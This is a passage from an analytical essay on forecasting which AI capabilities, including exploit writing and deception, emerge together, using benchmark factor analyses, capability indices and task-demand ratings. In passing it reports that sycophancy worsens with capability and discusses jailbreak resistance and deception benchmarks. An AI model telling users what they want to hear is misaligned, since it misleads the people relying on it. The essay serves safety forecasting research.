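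This correction adjusts the densities but not the links, which general ability also affects. Model 6 passes everything, so it strengthens every link in the network without showing which skills belong together. *How the Taxonomy of Products Drives the Economic Development of Countries* (Zaccaria, Cristelli and colleagues, 2014) addresses the same problem with diversified countries by dividing each country's contribution by the square root of its number of specialisms. If we do that here, the densities of Models 2 and 3 become 0.40 and 0.53, so the gap widens a little. If we leave out Model 6, they become 0.38 and 1.00. With six models, the size of the effect depends heavily on how we treat one of them.

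Including copies of a model also changes the network. Suppose the developer of Model 5 releases four distilled versions that pass the same three tests. The proximity of exploits to long tasks rises from 0.50 to 0.75, and its proximity to chemistry falls from 0.33 to 0.17. The gap between Models 2 and 3 more than triples, although the copies add no new evidence about how the skills are related. Counting each family of models once would be safer, but it would leave far fewer rows.

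Real scores are usually percentages, so a forecaster can remove general ability before setting any pass mark. The simplest way is to subtract each model's average score and correlate the residuals. But each model's residuals must then add up to zero, so a high residual on one test has to be offset by low ones on others. With five tests that vary equally, the average correlation between residuals is −0.25 whatever the skills are like. Estimating general ability from many other tests reduces this problem, which matters because Hidalgo and Stojkoski showed that a similar correction in trade data can produce two clusters in a world with only one input.

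### Why one deception result can't support a link

Only Model 6 passes deception, and it passes every other test too, so deception's proximity to another test is 1 divided by the number of models that pass that test. That gives 1/6 for coding, 1/4 for long tasks, 1/3 for chemistry and 1/2 for exploits. The ranking therefore reflects only how few models pass each of the other tests, even though deception's proximity to exploits is the same as that of long tasks, at 0.50.

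The link is also fragile. The proximity to exploits would fall to 0 if Model 6's pass turned out to be a grading error, and rise to 1 if Model 5 passed a retest. Correcting for how common each skill is would make the problem worse, because it would rank this link as the strongest even though it has the least evidence behind it. One model passes both exploits and deception, which is three times the one third of a model we would expect by chance. For long tasks and exploits, the ratio is only 1.5.

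The network is least reliable for skills that few models have yet, and these may be the skills a safety team most needs warning about.

### Which skill comes first

The proximity of 0.50 between long tasks and exploits is the same in both directions, so a developer can't use it to tell which skill usually comes first and could serve as a warning sign for the other.

The same table can't reliably show the order of the skills. Hosseinioun and colleagues ordered human skills with a rule that always points to the rarer skill. Here, every model that passes exploits also passes long tasks, but only half of those that pass long tasks pass exploits, so the rule draws an arrow from long tasks to exploits. It would also draw an arrow from chemistry to exploits, although Model 5 passes exploits without chemistry.

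Zaccaria and colleagues kept only the strongest link for each product and interpreted it as running from a required product to one that builds on it. They tested this method on simulated economies whose true order they knew. It recovered 81% of the links with 120 countries, but only 42% with 25 countries and fewer products. A table of AI models with a couple of dozen independent families would be closer to the 25-country case. Even the full trade data produced some odd links, with umbrellas appearing in a branch that ran from radio receivers to computers.

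Dates are a better guide to order. O'Clery, Yıldırım and Hausmann (2018), in *Productive Ecosystems and the Arrow of Development*, looked at what countries already made before a new product appeared. In their toy example, cars appear in 20 countries out of 100. Half of those 20 already made bicycles, compared with 10% of all countries, so bicycles get a ratio of 5. Milk was already present in 90% of both groups, so its ratio is 1 and it drops out. The strength of the arrow from product j to product i is the logarithm of this ratio:

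E(i,j) = log [ P(j present before, given that i appears) / P(j present before) ]

To apply this to the invented models, suppose that four developers released Models 1 to 4 last year, and that Models 5 and 6 are the successors of Models 3 and 4. Exploits have therefore appeared twice. Both predecessors passed coding, but so did all four of last year's models, so coding has a ratio of 1. Chemistry also has a ratio of 1, because half of the predecessors and half of last year's models passed it. Long tasks have a ratio of 2, because both predecessors passed them but only half of last year's models did. Coding now drops out, as milk did, and the direction of the remaining arrow comes from the order in which the skills appeared.

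O'Clery and colleagues built their network from exports in 1984–2008 and used it to predict new products in 2009–2015, a held-out period. Their network compared well with the product network and contained information that the product network lacked. Two appearances are far too few to draw any conclusion about AI. Even with many more, one skill appearing before another wouldn't prove that the first is necessary for the second. Stronger models start with more skills and also gain more, so some arrows would still reflect general ability.

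An experiment can get closer to cause and effect. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) trains models on different mixtures of data. It draws an arrow from skill A to skill B if an equal mix of data for both skills teaches B with no more data in total than B's data alone would take. A's data therefore has to be at least as useful for learning B as B's own. The results depended on how the researchers defined the skills. In one dataset, where the skills were types of instruction, 97.4% of possible arrows appeared, compared with only 3.9% where the skills were sources of legal text. Neither set of arrows would help much with forecasting. Applying the method to dangerous skills would also mean deliberately training models in hacking or deception.

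The closest thing to a map of dangerous skills, *AI Deception* (2025), is based on a reading of the literature rather than an analysis of test scores. It arranges the abilities that might support deception into a hierarchy, grouped under perceiving, planning and performing. These include a model's knowledge of itself and its ability to work out what others believe. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) covers AI skills more broadly, arranging 91 of them in three layers. In both papers, the links are hypotheses about which skills support which, not measured relationships.

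### Rating what each task demands

Economists can't list everything that a product requires, so Huang and Chen had to invent the inputs for their simulations. But AI researchers can read the test questions and judge what each one requires.

Zhou and colleagues do this with a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). They wrote 18 rating scales, most for abilities such as logical reasoning or for areas of knowledge. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A question about where someone will look for an object that was moved while she was away might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of these questions, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

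A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, measured on questions where no other demand is higher. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly, but that percentage depends on the mix of questions. If most of them were at level 5, the percentage would drop below 40%, while the ability would still be 4.3. If the pass mark were a percentage, the same model could pass or fail depending on the mix of questions.

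Ratings like these offer another way to link skills. Here are some invented ones, on three of the scales.

| Task | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of formal sciences | Modelling other minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Exploits | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Deception | 3 | 1 | 5 |

A model with abilities of 4, 4 and 3 can probably do the coding task. It is one level below what exploits demand in formal sciences, which include computer science, and two levels below what deception demands in modelling other minds, so exploits are closer. Coding demands no more than exploits on any scale, so a model should manage coding before exploits. Exploits and deception each demand more than the other on at least one scale, so either could come first.

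This comparison doesn't use any other model's results, so adding four distilled copies of a model would change nothing, and researchers could rate a deception test that no model has ever passed. The ADeLe Team sees this independence as the main advantage over methods that look for structure in a population of models. If nearly every model has an ability, or nearly none does, it causes almost no variation in the scores and those methods will miss it. In the worked example, coding and deception are these two cases.

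The ratings also help check whether a test measures the skill in its name. The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks claim to measure with what their questions demand. The best match was 40%, and nine benchmarks scored zero. If that is typical, many columns in a score matrix do not represent a single skill, so links between them are hard to interpret even when calculated carefully.

How well do the ratings predict? For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to forecast from the demand ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. They measured accuracy as the chance that a question the model gets right received a higher forecast than one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 for unfamiliar benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same forecasts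 from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but dropped to 0.69 on unfamiliar benchmarks. (A summary in Microsoft's *ADeLe* gives "~88% accuracy" on new tasks. That seems to be GPT-4o's score of 0.88 on this measure for familiar tasks, and it isn't a percentage of correct forecasts.)

These are good results, but they don't show that the 18 scales are the true components of AI skill. Zhou and colleagues got similar accuracy with only six of them. Other researchers have divided AI skills differently, and *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies 45 capabilities from a review of 5,683 papers. The ADeLe Team thinks the initial choice of scales matters less than testing how well they predict.

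The questions also cover the dangerous skills thinly. Only about 300 measure how well models understand other minds, which probably matters for deception. Few involve acting over many steps, as hacking and autonomous work do, and none of the scales covers propensities. The hardest questions were too easy for the best models of the time, and models have improved a great deal since.

Perhaps the largest gap is that Zhou and colleagues predicted how existing models would do on new tasks. A developer who wants to know which dangerous skills will emerge together in its next model has to predict that model's abilities first. Coding and exploits may arrive close together if logical reasoning and knowledge of computer science rise together, but they may not if one rises much faster than the other. The developer can't tell which will happen by rating the tasks.

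## The view that one general ability raises every skill

If one general ability raises every skill, a forecaster may not need a network of related skills. Skills then differ mainly in how much of that ability they require, so models gain the easier ones first. A developer whose newest model has just become good at long coding tasks should next test for the easiest dangerous skill the model doesn't yet have, whether or not it is related to coding.

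This approach also needs much less data. With 40 tests, a forecaster using a network has to estimate a proximity for each of 780 pairs, while ranking the tests by difficulty takes only 40 numbers. Tacchella and colleagues blamed the product network's poor forecasts partly on having too many pairs and too few countries, and there are fewer independent families of AI models than countries. Simple baselines were hard to beat in trade forecasting, so even someone who believes in groups of related skills should check that a network forecasts better than the difficulty ranking before trusting it.

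### The curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI sums up each model's general ability in one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

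score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Plotted against capability, the score follows an S-shaped curve that stays near 0% for weak models, climbs, and levels off near 100%.

A benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. A model with a capability of 140 should therefore do better on WeirdML (39% against 25%), while a model at 150 should do better on ARC-AGI (72% against 59%).

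Capability and difficulty can't be measured directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. The method can compare two models that share no benchmark, as long as other models have been tested on the benchmarks of both. It doesn't use release dates or computing power. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Its scale is set arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models are meaningful.

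### Skills of equal difficulty appear together

Suppose today's best model scores 150 on the index and the best models gain 15 points a year. That is roughly the pace Ho and colleagues estimated in late 2025, converted to the index's present scale. The table shows how long the best models would take to reach three different scores on three invented tests.

| Test | Difficulty | Slope | Months to 20% | Months to 50% | Months to 80% |
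|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long coding tasks | 150 | 0.2 | already there | 0 | 5.5 |
| Exploits | 165 | 0.2 | 6.5 | 12 | 17.5 |
| Translating poetry | 165 | 0.1 | 1 | 12 | 23 |

If the pass mark is 50%, the skills of writing exploits and translating poetry both emerge a year from now, although they have little in common except their difficulty. Writing exploits has much more in common with coding but emerges a year later than coding does.

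For a pass mark p and a yearly gain g, the waiting time in years is

t = [D + ln(p/(1 − p))/α − C] / g

The first two terms in the bracket add up to the capability a model needs to pass. If capability grows by 15 points a year, two skills emerge within six months of each other when the capabilities they need are less than 7.5 points apart. A single large release can also add several skills at once. If the developer's next model were at 166, it would pass both exploits and poetry translation at 50%.

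The order of the skills can depend on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 20%, poetry translation comes more than five months before exploits, and with 80% it comes more than five months after. So ranking skills by difficulty gives a single order only if their slopes are similar or the forecaster has fixed the pass mark.

If one general ability raised every skill, a relatedness network would add nothing, because the table of passes and fails would be perfectly nested, meaning any model that passed at one skill would also pass at every easier one. Exploits and poetry translation would have a proximity of 1 at the 50% mark only because they are equally difficult.

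The dates are less certain than the order. When Ho and colleagues let the growth rate change once, it nearly doubled around April 2024 in the best fit, from 0.35 to 0.69 of their original units a year. They also tested a forecast from September 2024, a month they picked as an especially hard test. A forecast based on the trend up to then would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when developers widely adopted reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Faster growth brings every date forward and narrows the gaps between them, but it doesn't change the order.

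*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, questions what a point on the scale means. It argues that the size of a point comes from the assumed S-curve and that other curves could fit the scores just as well. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about equally well. The essay adds that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, so steady growth on the index may partly reflect this design choice. Both points cast much more doubt on the dates than on the order. The index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models, which doesn't depend on the size of a point.

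One general ability could also explain the Firefox result. Perhaps writing working attacks was harder than finding flaws, success at it rises steeply with general ability, and Mythos Preview was the first Anthropic model with enough of that ability. But this would have been hard to predict. Almost every attempt before Mythos Preview had failed, and scores near zero fit a test that is slightly too hard for current models about as well as one that is far too hard. Ho and colleagues think they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them yet. Like a relatedness network, ranking skills by difficulty therefore works worst for skills that hardly any model has.

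### How closely benchmarks agree

The equation fits most benchmarks fairly well. It accounts for 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. But several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, and worse on GeoBench, which tests working out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. So the order in which skills arrive may differ somewhat between developers.

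Epoch AI also checked the agreement between benchmarks without assuming a curve. It took 17 benchmarks, chosen so that at least five models had taken both benchmarks in any pair, and compared how they ranked the models. The median rank correlation was 0.73. For two benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, it was 0.79, and for two in different categories 0.68. (Further down, the same page gives the number of benchmarks as 15 and swaps the two category figures, apparently by mistake.)

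The small gap between 0.79 and 0.68 is good evidence for the one-ability view. If skills came in tight groups, two maths benchmarks should rank models much more similarly than a maths benchmark and a coding one. But squaring the correlation of 0.73 gives 0.53, so one benchmark's ranking accounts for only about half the variation in another's, and chance errors are unlikely to explain all of the rest.

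The bigger problem is that scores on almost any two tests will correlate when the models were released years apart. For example, four models from 2021 might score either 10 or 20 on each of two tests of unrelated skills, in every combination, while four from 2026 score either 80 or 90, again in every combination. The correlation between the tests is 0 within each year but 0.98 across all eight models. Epoch AI's scores for time horizons are a real example. They run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank those models in the same order.

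A developer can use a shared upward trend to forecast what models will be able to do in two years, whatever causes the trend, provided it continues. But the trend doesn't help predict which of two models released in the same month is more likely to have a dangerous skill.

### One factor in 156 models

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general intelligence to explain it. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues looked for common factors in AI models' scores. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac studied the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. They preferred to call it "achievement" rather than intelligence, because the scores seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than an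 ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analyzed 156 models' scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. To decide how many factors to keep, the researchers used parallel analysis, which compares the factors in the real scores with those in random data, and it supported only one. Squaring a benchmark's loading gives the share of its variation that the factor accounts for.

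| Benchmark | What it tests | Share due to the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 89% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 86% |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks at a computer's command line | 70% |
| τ-bench | Using tools while talking to a user | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from many fields | 59% |

A model's general ability largely determines its score on tasks as different as science questions and programming problems. It explains less of the variation in scores on Terminal-Bench and τ-bench, the benchmarks closest to autonomous work, but still accounts for about two thirds on each. Particular skills may therefore matter more on these two benchmarks.

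The same researchers found a test on which scores may be unrelated to general ability. They gave ten models pattern-completion puzzles of the kind used in intelligence tests. Scores on the puzzles had a correlation of 0.09 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.6, but that would still be lower than the correlation for most of the standard tests.

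### Has the general factor weakened?

David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* follows the general factor over time across 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, averaging 0.82. For the 19 models with scores on five core benchmarks of knowledge, maths, science and programming, the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variation. It still accounted for 77% after Krakauer removed the trend in scores over time.

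In people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in test scores. Developers build each AI model to improve on the one before, which pushes all the scores up together, so a larger share for AI models doesn't mean that their intelligence is more unified.

Krakauer also ran the analysis separately for models released at about the same time. The table shows the first component's share, with the number of models in brackets.

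| Released | Five benchmarks | Four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (7) | 92% (8) |
| April to September 2024 | 77% (7) | 80% (7) |
| From September 2024 | too few scores | 64% (4) |

The first two rows are the best answer to the worry about dates, because the models in each group came out within about a year of one another and one component still dominates. Krakauer attributes the later decline to specialisation, as developers moved from simply building larger models to training them for step-by-step reasoning, coding and tool use.

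The evidence for this decline comes from very few models, however. If seven models had purely random scores on five benchmarks, the first component's share would exceed 58% about one time in twenty. A share of 77% is clearly above that, but the drop from 92% to 77% could easily be partly due to which seven models were in each group. The 64% comes from four models on four benchmarks, which is too few even to check against random data. Krakauer's test for a change over time found one in early 2024, but successive steps in the test share almost all their models, and Krakauer warns that the test can confuse a trend with a change in structure.

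The benchmarks may also have caused part of the decline. Average scores on the five benchmarks rose from 59% in the first group to 80% in the second. As models approach full marks, the real differences between them shrink and chance errors account for more of the remaining variation. This lowers correlations even if a single ability is behind every score. Harder benchmarks would help show whether models have really become more specialised.

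Krakauer's most striking exception is a correlation of only 0.04, or almost none, between HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult knowledge questions. In the 156-model analysis, LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro have loadings of 0.93 and 0.83. If one factor accounts for the link between them, their correlation should be the product of those loadings, about 0.76. LiveCodeBench is a different programming benchmark from HumanEval, but the 156-model sample is much larger than Krakauer's, so the exception probably comes mostly from having few models. Krakauer also looked for a second factor, and none passed the comparison with random data in any group large enough to test.

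### Dangerous knowledge and general ability

Neither Krakauer's benchmarks nor the ten in the 156-model analysis were designed to measure dangerous skills. *Safetywashing* (2024), an early study that did include such a measure, tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. Its researchers gave 26 chat models a capability score, the first principal component of 12 ordinary benchmarks, which accounted for 71% of the variation. They calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models followed that score.

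The paper measures hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for knowledge useful to an attacker. In the models tested, this knowledge rose with general capability, with correlations of 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (The paper prints them as negative because it counts a lower WMDP score as safer.) The ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, although a single benchmark usually correlates better with a combined score than with another single benchmark.

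Scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark often used in research on truthfulness and deception, also correlated with general capability, at 0.81. The benchmark tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, so a model can do well by knowing more. A good score is therefore weak evidence about whether the model deceives.

Tests of propensity gave different results. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, got worse as models became more capable, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the safer behaviour. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, had weaker correlations with capability, between −0.28 and −0.43. The one-ability view is about what models can do and gives no reason to expect a particular change in what they tend to do. The researchers warned against guessing the correlation from the type of test and recommended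 measuring it each time.

These results have two limits. First, the chat models ranged from half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to more than a hundred times that, and a wide range of sizes raises correlations just as a wide range of dates does. Second, WMDP tests knowledge, and a model may be able to answer questions about software flaws without being able to exploit one.

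Ho and colleagues later tested whether their capability scores could predict time horizons, which the evaluator METR uses to measure the length of tasks a model can complete. METR's tasks were not among the 38 benchmarks. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. General capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

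SWE-bench Verified predicted performance on METR's tasks worse than guessing the average did. Those tasks are largely about software, so a relatedness network would probably have ranked a coding benchmark like this one as the best predictor. The overall score, which mixes coding with many unrelated skills, predicted autonomous work far better.

This is probably the most direct evidence that a developer could do without a network, but it isn't conclusive. Only about 25 models had both measures, and fewer had a SWE-bench Verified score. The researchers also split the models at random rather than by date, so later models helped predict earlier ones. Because the models came out over several years, some of the 85% must reflect the shared trend.

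### What the benchmarks leave out

A general factor summarises only the tests that go into it. If nobody has built a test for a skill, that skill can't lower the factor's share of the variation, however independent it is. Ho and colleagues think their list probably leans towards maths and reasoning. When they repeatedly dropped some of the benchmarks at random, the median growth rate was 0.54 units a year instead of 0.55. This suggests that the growth rate depends little on the choice among existing benchmarks, but it can't show the effect of adding a kind of test that was never on the list.

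Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reports that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 to build a separate index for cyber skills. A high correlation among the general index's benchmarks is therefore not good evidence that hacking skill rises with general ability.

The index can also miss a dangerous model. Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. A model trained mainly for hacking could therefore score low, and a safety team that tested only models above some level of general capability would then skip it.

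Even if one ability raises every skill, developers would still have to build tests for the dangerous ones. To work out where hacking or deception comes in the order in which skills emerge, they would need scores from several models, with enough of them well above zero to show where scores begin to climb. Before any model scores that high, ratings of what the tasks demand, like those of Zhou and colleagues, might give a rough idea of the difficulty.

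## The view that some skills also move together as groups

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, general ability left nearly a third of the variation unexplained on the two benchmarks closest to autonomous work. Some of that is probably chance error. But if models that are better at long coding tasks than their general ability predicts also tend to be better than predicted at writing exploits, a relatedness network could use that link to forecast one skill from the other.

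This view can be true even if there is a strong general factor, as long as different skills still correlate after analysts remove the effect of general progress. Those correlations are useful for forecasting only if they persist in new models.

### Removing the effect of release date

The first step is to remove the upward trend that all the scores share. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) did this using data on 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear several times. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work. GDPval covers professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 covers command-line jobs, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking cover using tools to serve a customer. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on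 all 12 benchmarks.

Zhu set four hypotheses and their pass thresholds 59 minutes before collecting the data, according to the file timestamps. This made it harder to choose thresholds that suited the results. The second hypothesis had two parts.

| Hypothesis | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The first factor holds over 50% of the variation the benchmarks share | 74.5% | Met |
| Release date accounts for at least 30% of the variation in that factor | 50.5% | Met |
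| Removing release date lowers the factor's share by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Just missed |
| The economic benchmarks then form a factor of their own | Only one factor in total | Not met |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | R² of 0.808 against 0.771 | Met |

To remove the effect of date, Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark,

score = a + b × release date + residual

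and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals, which measure how well a model did for its date. In the earlier example of eight models from 2021 and 2026, this adjustment would bring the correlation down from 0.98 to 0.

In the real data, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. But the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop or a very large one. When Zhu kept one row per model, leaving 89 rows, the drop was 24.1 points. The adjustment also removes real progress, since later models are better partly because developers have improved at building them.

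The starting figure of 74.5% is uncertain too. Zhu had to extract three factors to calculate it, because a single factor would account for 100% of the shared variation by definition. The share was 90.2% with one row per model and 94.5% when Zhu used ranks instead of scores. One factor dominates, but its share depends heavily on the method.

### Do the economic benchmarks form a group?

Zhu counted the factors by parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds a threshold from random data. An eigenvalue of 1 represents as much variation as one average benchmark contributes. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. After the date adjustment, parallel analysis again kept only one factor, so the economic benchmarks do not form a group under the rule fixed in advance.

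Zhu still extracted three factors as an exploratory step, and they looked fairly sensible. All four economic benchmarks loaded most strongly on the first factor, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. Graduate-level science questions dominated the second factor, and research-level physics problems dominated the third. But the third factor correlated at about 0.7 with each of the others. AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge, also had a loading of 0.69 on the first factor, higher than two of the economic benchmarks.

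The prediction test gave the groups view better support. Zhu held back one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. One set of forecasts used a model's average on the eleven, and another used three factors estimated from the same eleven. Zhu estimated the factors using only models outside the group being predicted, so the test models' scores could not affect them.

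The average alone accounted for 77.1% of the variation in the held-out scores, and the three factors accounted for 80.8%, so the factors removed about a sixth of the error that the average left. The 95% interval for the improvement excluded zero, and predictions improved clearly on three of the four benchmarks. Five factors accounted for about 83% of the variation.

There are several reasons for caution about this gain:

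- It isn't specific to economic skills. The other eight benchmarks improved by slightly more on average, so the result suggests that the table has more than one dimension without showing that economic skills form one of them.
- It depends on the forecasting method. Zhu got it with two linear methods, but with two methods based on decision trees the average predicted all four economic benchmarks better than the factors did. The trees also made larger errors overall, perhaps because 96 rows are too few for them, so Zhu gives more weight to the linear results.
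- Some benchmarks are close relatives. When Zhu held back Terminal-Bench v2.1, the other eleven still included Terminal-Bench Hard, a harder set of similar tasks. Holding back all the economic benchmarks at once would be a stricter test, which Zhu did not run.
- Zhu never tried the average together with the release date. Some of the factors' advantage may therefore come from tracking when a model came out.

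### How both tests can be right

The counting rule finds only one factor, even though extra factors help with prediction. This is largely because a real group of modest size can hardly pass the rule when the general factor is this strong. With twelve benchmarks, the eigenvalues must add up to 12, and the first was 9.53, which left 2.47 for the other eleven. To pass the threshold of 1.57, the second factor would have needed nearly two thirds of that remainder. It had 37%, which is well above the 9% it would get from an even split but not enough to count.

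The same thing happens in the invented table of five models and four tests, where coding clearly pairs with hacking, and essays with persuasion. The residuals for coding and hacking correlate at 0.73, but the second eigenvalue is only 0.79, so a standard count of factors would give one and miss both pairs.

A prediction test is easier to pass because even a small reduction in errors can count, if the extra information produces it consistently across many models. That is closer to what a forecaster wants to know. But Zhu was filling in the scores of existing models, not forecasting those of a new one.

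### Removing the effect of model size

Ryan Kearns made a similar adjustment for size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that earlier language models did poorly on. The puzzles range from spotting sarcasm to working out which shape a piece of code draws.

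For each set, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve of score against the number of parameters. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation, depending on the set. Subtracting the fitted curves from the scores lowered the average correlation between sets from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative. The first component's share of the variation fell from about 62% to 49%.

This shows that size explains only part of why models do well on many tests at once. The rest may come from general ability rather than groups of skills, because two models of the same size can differ in general ability if one was trained better. The number of factors is better evidence for groups. Parallel analysis kept five factors in the raw scores and six in the residuals, though the sixth barely passed.

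In Kearns, a plain factor analysis produced a dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation. Kearns's preferred model accounts for size and also puts the scores on a scale that stretches out differences near the bottom and top. Its three largest factors have 41%, 36% and 14%. The change of scale explains nearly all of the drop from 72%, because the new scale with no adjustment for size gave almost the same shares, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Zhu at first attributed the drop to the adjustment for size and based the 15-point threshold on that reading, then corrected the reading but kept the threshold. In Zhu's own data, a similar change of scale had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share to 91.8%.

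### Why studies find different numbers of factors

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They named each factor after the tasks with the highest loadings on it, such as "long-document comprehension" and "graduate-level reasoning". The table compares their count with four others, including an early one by Burnell and colleagues.

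| Study | Models | Tests | Counting rule | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalue above 1, and 85% of variation | 8 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |

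Some of the disagreement comes from the rules for choosing how many factors to keep. Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, is lenient when there are nearly as many tests as models. It would keep more than a dozen factors from a table of random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks. Different rules can also give different answers for the same table. Parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule both found one factor in Zhu's scores, whereas a rule that rewards close fit and penalises complexity found four.

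Parallel analysis becomes less strict as the number of models grows. In Zhu's table of 96 rows, the second factor needed an eigenvalue of 1.57. With 4,395 rows, random eigenvalues are barely above 1, so much smaller factors can pass. That is reasonable if the rows are independent. But many models on the open leaderboard are modified copies of the same few originals, so the effective number of independent models is probably far lower.

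The number of groups also depends on which tests researchers choose. Two of the puzzle sets in Kearns's data cover attributes of items in a list, one about penguins and the other about coloured objects, and their scores correlate at 0.93. Near-duplicates like these can help to create a factor. Researchers who include many small variations on a few kinds of puzzle will find more groups than those who include one test of each kind.

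Analysts also choose how to rotate the factors, which means describing the same pattern along different axes. To show how much difference this makes, here are the loadings of the four tests in the invented table before and after a rotation.

| Test | General | Technical minus verbal | Technical | Verbal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Hacking | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
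| Essays | 0.88 | −0.44 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Persuasion | 0.88 | −0.44 | 0.31 | 0.94 |

The first two columns of numbers describe the general ability and the contrast from the original analysis. The last two describe a technical ability and a verbal ability, each accounting for 48% of the variation. The two descriptions fit the scores equally well and lead to the same predictions. Maimon and colleagues used a rotation that favors factors with high loadings on only a few tests, which tends to split a general factor among the groups. Their eight factors are therefore compatible with a strong general ability.

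### How solid are the eight factors?

Maimon and colleagues have good evidence that their eight factors are unlikely to be due to chance. When they left out a random 30% of the models, all eight reappeared with little change, and leaving out any single task made almost no difference. The factors differ in strength, though. The highest loading on "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38, so that factor accounts for at most about 14% of the variation in any task.

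The groups often don't match the apparent subjects of the tests. GPQA and TriviaQA both contain factual questions, but they loaded on different factors. Mathematics problems loaded on the same factor as judging whether a summary is faithful to its source, perhaps because small errors ruin the answer in both. A safety team that grouped skills by test name would have got these cases wrong.

Maimon and colleagues found that on seven of the eight factors, the top models were fairly small ones whose training closely matched the skill. Groups of this kind could change whenever developers change what they train for.

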